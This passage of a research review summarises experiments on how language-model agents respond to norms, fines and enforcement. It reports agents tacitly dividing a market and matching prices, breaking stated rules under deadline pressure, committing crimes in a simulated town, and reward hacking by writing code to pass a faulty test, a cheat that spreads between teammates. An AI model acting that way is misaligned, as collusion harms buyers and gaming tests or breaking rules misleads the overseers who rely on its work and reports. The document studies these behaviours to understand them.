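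A sixth learner, the regulator, sets a norm and earns more when the players together earn more. The norm is a consumption limit and a multiplier that sets the fine for exceeding it. A game lasts 1,000 turns unless the stock runs out first.

Cheang and colleagues first varied how often the regulator could revise the norm. With a revision every 50 turns, the players consumed at most about 600,000 units per game, compared with the about 750,000 that would be available if the resource always grew at its peak rate. Consumption later fell by a third, probably because training became unstable. With a revision every 500 turns, which allows only two norms per game, consumption never reached the level it did under faster regulators. A slow regulator has less time to prevent a collapse and fewer chances to learn.

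Cheang and colleagues then fixed the multiplier at 0.5, 1, 2 or 3. Consumption settled at a higher level with 2 and 3, and letting the regulator choose the multiplier brought no noticeable benefit. They suggest that a heavier fine gives the players a stronger signal to learn from. The deterrence condition leaves out this effect because it assumes that agents already know what they will lose by a violation.

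The experiment doesn't test for Nash equilibrium. All five players used the same learned policy, so no player could learn to exceed the limit while the others kept to it.

### A market that two firms can divide

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to run two firms in a simulated Cournot market, where firms choose quantities and the total determines the price. The firms can make two products, A and B. The paper bases the market on a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which a product sells for 100 − *Q*/2 if the firms make *Q* units of it in total. Firm 1 can make A for 40 a unit and B for 50, and firm 2 has the opposite costs. Each firm can make up to 100 units per round.

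Suppose each firm makes 60 units of its cheaper product and decides whether to add 20 units of the other. These figures give the following profits, with firm 1's first:

| | Firm 2 makes only B | Firm 2 makes both |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 makes only A | 1,800, 1,800 | 1,200, 2,000 |
| Firm 1 makes both | 2,000, 1,200 | 1,400, 1,400 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, but the designer wants the agents to defect, because the firms' cooperation raises prices for buyers. If the firms divide the market, each product costs 70. If they can choose any quantities, then in the single-round equilibrium each firm makes about 46.7 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 26.7 of the other. The price is then about 63, and each firm earns 1,444.

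In a repeated market, the threat of competition can keep each firm to its own products. Lin and colleagues found that firms run by GPT-4o soon divided the market, although nobody told them to collude and they could not send messages. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes similar behaviour among three to eight Claude agents setting prices in a market. The agents agreed on minimum prices by the third round when they had a private channel, and matched each other's prices to the penny through the public listings when they did not.

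### How the study scores collusion

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give each run a score from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe). The score depends on how far two measures exceed their values in the single-round equilibrium:

- **Specialisation** is the standard deviation of a firm's two quantities divided by their mean. It is 0 if the firm makes equal amounts and 1 if it makes only one product.
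- **Concentration** is the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. It is 0.5 if they share the product equally and 1 if one firm has a monopoly.

Applying the definitions to some examples, in which both firms behave alike, gives these scores:

| Units of a firm's cheaper and dearer product | Specialisation | Concentration | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46.7 and 26.7 (equilibrium) | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0 |
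| 50 and 20 | 0.43 | 0.59 | 2 |
| 55 and 15 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 3 |
| 60 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 30 and 30 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |

In the last row, the firms make 60 units of each product in total, so the price is 70, the same as when they divide the market. Each firm earns 1,500, which is more than in the competitive equilibrium, but the score is still 0 because it measures market division rather than high prices.

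### A rule in the prompt and a rule with fines

The study compares three conditions, with 90 runs of each:

- **No rule.** The prompt tells each firm to maximise its long-run profit.
- **Stated rule.** The prompt also prohibits collusion, market division and restricting output, and warns that somebody may be monitoring the firms.
- **Enforced rule.** A program checks each round's public figures for signs of collusion, including specialisation and concentration. It first warns a firm, then fines it 35%, 75% or 100% of its profit for the round, and can finally suspend it from the market. A firm that improves for two rounds earns a credit towards a lower penalty.

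Three models played against copies of themselves and against each other. The table gives the average score for all six pairings together and for the three pairs of copies:

| Condition | All pairings | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-5 Mini | Grok-4 Fast | Runs with severe collusion (all pairings) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 2.80 | 2.93 | 3.20 | 50% |
| Stated rule | 3.02 | 2.73 | 3.60 | 2.40 | 44% |
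| Enforced rule | 1.82 | 1.93 | 2.07 | 1.53 | 6% |

The stated rule made little difference overall. Under it, Grok-4 Fast firms colluded less and GPT-5 Mini firms colluded more. The enforced rule lowered the score in all six pairings.

A payoff maximiser would also respond to these fines. With the profits calculated above, a firm earns 356 more per round by dividing the market than by competing. The lowest fine is 35% of 1,800, or 630, so collusion earns less than competing once the program fines more than about 56% of collusive rounds.

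But the program imposed 427 fines and took some action against a firm in 81 of the 90 runs. If the threat had been enough, the program would rarely have had to carry it out. The firms seem to have adjusted after penalties, more like the players in the fishery than like agents who work out the consequences in advance.

The fines may not be the main cause, either. The notices that firms received under the enforced rule also advised them to diversify across products, and a firm that followed this advice would have lowered its score even if it ignored the fines. No condition included the notices without the fines, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Average total profit fell from 79,829 without a rule to 66,815 under the enforced rule, but the fines account for part of the drop, so it does not show how much buyers gained.

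### Stated rules that agents obey

Other models have obeyed a stated rule that carried no penalty. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, asked twelve models to choose a supplier of toner cartridges. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and had no environmental certificate, while the cheapest certified one charged $5,200. When told that a regulation required certified suppliers, with no mention of a fine, ten of the models obeyed every time.

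They then added a fine. The small fine was $2,400 with an "unlikely" audit, so breaking the rule still saved money on average. The large fine was $7,200 with a "likely" audit, which makes obedience cheaper if the chance of an audit is above one third. The table shows how often some of the models obeyed:

| Model | Rule as a command, no fine | Rule as a command, small fine | Rule only described, no fine |
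|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 40% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 32% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 19% |

A payoff maximiser would break the rule if there were no fine or a small one, and obey it if the fine were large. Gemini 3 Flash always obeyed when there was no fine or a large one, but obeyed about a third of the time when the fine was small. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine. A fine can make a prohibited act seem like something people may do if they pay for it. In the formal models, by contrast, a fine can only make a violation less attractive.

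Obedience was also fragile. When the prompt only described the regulation and mentioned the small fine, obedience fell to 9% or less in all twelve models after an employee appealed to an urgent deadline. Each percentage comes from at most 25 requests, so small differences mean little. The agents also acted alone and spent their employer's money, so the experiment tests obedience but not equilibrium.

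A stated rule may have worked better here than in the market because agents could more easily tell whether they were following it. An agent can check whether a supplier has a certificate. Market division is a pattern over many rounds that depends on both firms, so a firm can't easily tell from its own decision whether it is breaking the rule. (The coalitional norms of Wu and colleagues have the same difficulty.) The two studies also used different models, which may account for some of the difference.

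### Blocking or punishing crimes

*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) compared regimentation with sanctions in a simulated town. Ten agents, all running the same Grok model, could work, vote and talk. They could also steal, punch, intimidate others and set fire to buildings. One agent, Anchor, had a profile with instructions to provoke conflict.

In five runs without enforcement, the agents committed 191 crimes. When the software blocked every criminal action, they committed none. With sanctions for proven crimes, they committed 267 when proof depended on witnesses and 260 when it came from a signed record of every action. But victims had to walk to the police station to report a crime, and few did.

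In a further experiment, agents could report a crime from anywhere. They now reported about a third of crimes, and the signed record proved 92% of the reports, compared with 42% for witnesses. The agents committed 118 crimes with the record and 154 with witnesses. Anchor committed most of the crimes in both cases. After half of all sanctions, the sanctioned agent committed another crime within about an hour of game time.

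The agents may still have been responding to their payoffs. Hyland-Wood and colleagues calculate that an agent gained 80 points of influence from an act of intimidation and lost 210 from a proven report. At a reporting rate of 33%, the average penalty was about 69 points with certain proof and 34 with witnesses, both less than the gain. By the deterrence condition, the penalty for a proven report would have had to exceed about 242 points with certain proof and 500 with witnesses.

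Even that might not have stopped Anchor, which treated reports against it as more of the conflict it was meant to create. In Bulling and Dastani's terms, it resembled a driver whose goals have nothing to do with fines. The other nine agents committed 11 crimes when the signed record served as proof and 28 when witnesses did. They may have responded to the better proof or just to the statement in their prompt that every reported crime would be proven.

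In a final experiment, the enforcer was an interested party. The agents belonged to three organisations, one of which ran the platform. When that organisation was programmed to cheat, its agents committed 71 crimes without punishment, and all 55 of its false reports led to sanctions against innocent agents. When the other organisations checked every action themselves, the same cheating had no effect. These results follow largely from the design, but they show why the regress of enforcers matters in practice.

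The evidence comes from one model and short runs, and the researchers were testing technology they had helped design. Blocking also worked only for listed actions. In one run that capped the number of crimes of each type, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and began punching each other.

### Paying to punish

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) let the agents in a public-goods game punish each other, whereas the town's software imposed the sanctions. In each of 15 rounds, seven copies of a model received 20 tokens each and chose between two groups, one with sanctions and one without. They then decided how much to contribute to their group's fund, which grew by 60% before the members shared it equally. Members of the group with sanctions received 20 more tokens, which they could keep or use to change each other's payoffs. Each token used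 this way lowered another member's payoff by 3 or raised it by 1.

If all seven agents join the same group, each token contributed returns only 1.6/7, or about 0.23, to the contributor. An agent therefore gains about 15.4 by keeping its 20 tokens instead of contributing them. It loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token on punishing it. One token from each would be enough to deter it, but a payoff maximiser would leave the punishing to the others.

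| Agents | Average contribution | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98.5% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |
| People in an earlier study | 18.3 | 92.9% (final rounds) | 1.66 |

In experiments by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B contributed about as much as people did but hardly ever punished, so fear of punishment probably doesn't explain its cooperation. The reasoning model o1-mini came closer to the game-theoretic prediction, often contributing little or nothing and giving maximising its own payoff as the reason. Results for other reasoning models were mixed, and two of those models were run only once. All the models tested are now old, so the experiments show that models can differ greatly in how closely they resemble payoff maximisers,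 but not how current models behave.

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) also adds costly punishment to a public-goods game. The option to punish raised final contributions by about 12 tokens among people but lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens among language-model agents. Agents punished in one round were no more likely to punish in the next, so there was little sign of retaliation.

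In the simulated marketplace of *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), costly sanctions did worse than every other mechanism because agents left the punishing to others, as in Axelrod's norms game. Agents also broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that fell due. A mediator did well because neither side could defect once both had handed it their trade. Agents also didn't cheat in the trades they made directly, possibly because they could have used the mediator instead.

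The evidence on contracts is mixed. *CoopEval* (2026) compares mechanisms in four social dilemmas, including the Prisoner's Dilemma. Hyland-Wood and colleagues report that contracts and mediation sustained far more cooperation in these dilemmas than repeated play or reputation did. The details of a contract therefore matter, especially whether an agent can break it. The core assumes binding agreements, which a breakable contract does not provide.

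### Cheating that spreads

Agents may also learn from each other which rules they can ignore. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Vaid instructed them not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report any problem they could not solve as specified.

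Most of the experiments used gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% broke the rule, so the stated norm was fairly effective without enforcement. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat then cheated too.

Rejecting the cheat gave only limited protection. In one experiment, adding a note to the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and the teammate had been penalized reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. In another, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents (34%) that then saw one of these cheats also cheated.

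A payoff maximiser might do the same. In most of the experiments, the automatic check also rejected honest code, because that code failed the faulty test. Rejection therefore did not make cheating worse than honesty, so it was not a sanction in the formal sense. The record also showed agents how to pass the test. Vaid considers this a possible explanation, alongside the idea that acceptance works as permission. Removing rejected work from the record might help with both, but this was not tested in the experiments.

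Visible penalties had a stronger effect in the study of toner purchases, where telling Grok 4.1 Fast that another company had been fined raised its compliance from 8% to 92%. The fine was a sign that the agent's own company might be next. In Vaid's experiment, the faulty test stayed in place after the note about the teammate's penalty, so honest code still failed it.

Warnings worked better than rejection if they came early. In a team with one cheater and no labels on the work, 61 of 80 agents cheated. One warning from an honest teammate reduced this to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. Once the cheat was labelled as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning.

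The effect also depended on the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 trials and reported the faulty test every time. In networks of 256 gpt-5.6-luna agents working on one problem, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second problem, no agents cheated. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they are better evidence of how cheating spreads than of how often it starts.

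In the compliance games of Ågotnes and colleagues, each agent already knows its options and decides once whether to obey, so violations do not spread in this way. Among the agents discussed here, a single violation can change what other agents know how to do and what they think the system permits. A norm's resilience, the number of violations it can absorb, is then a poor guide to its safety, because one violation can cause many more.

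### Copies that deviate together

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by deviating alone, but copies of the same model may deviate together. Anthropic describes a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which agents that could communicate all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time. Stability against a single deviation offers little reassurance if the same reasoning leads every agent to deviate in the same round.

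Using different models does not necessarily prevent this kind of coordination. In the Cournot market without a rule, pairs of different models had average collusion scores of 2.93 to 3.60, while pairs of the same model scored 2.80 to 3.20. Dividing the market raised both firms' profits, whichever models ran them.
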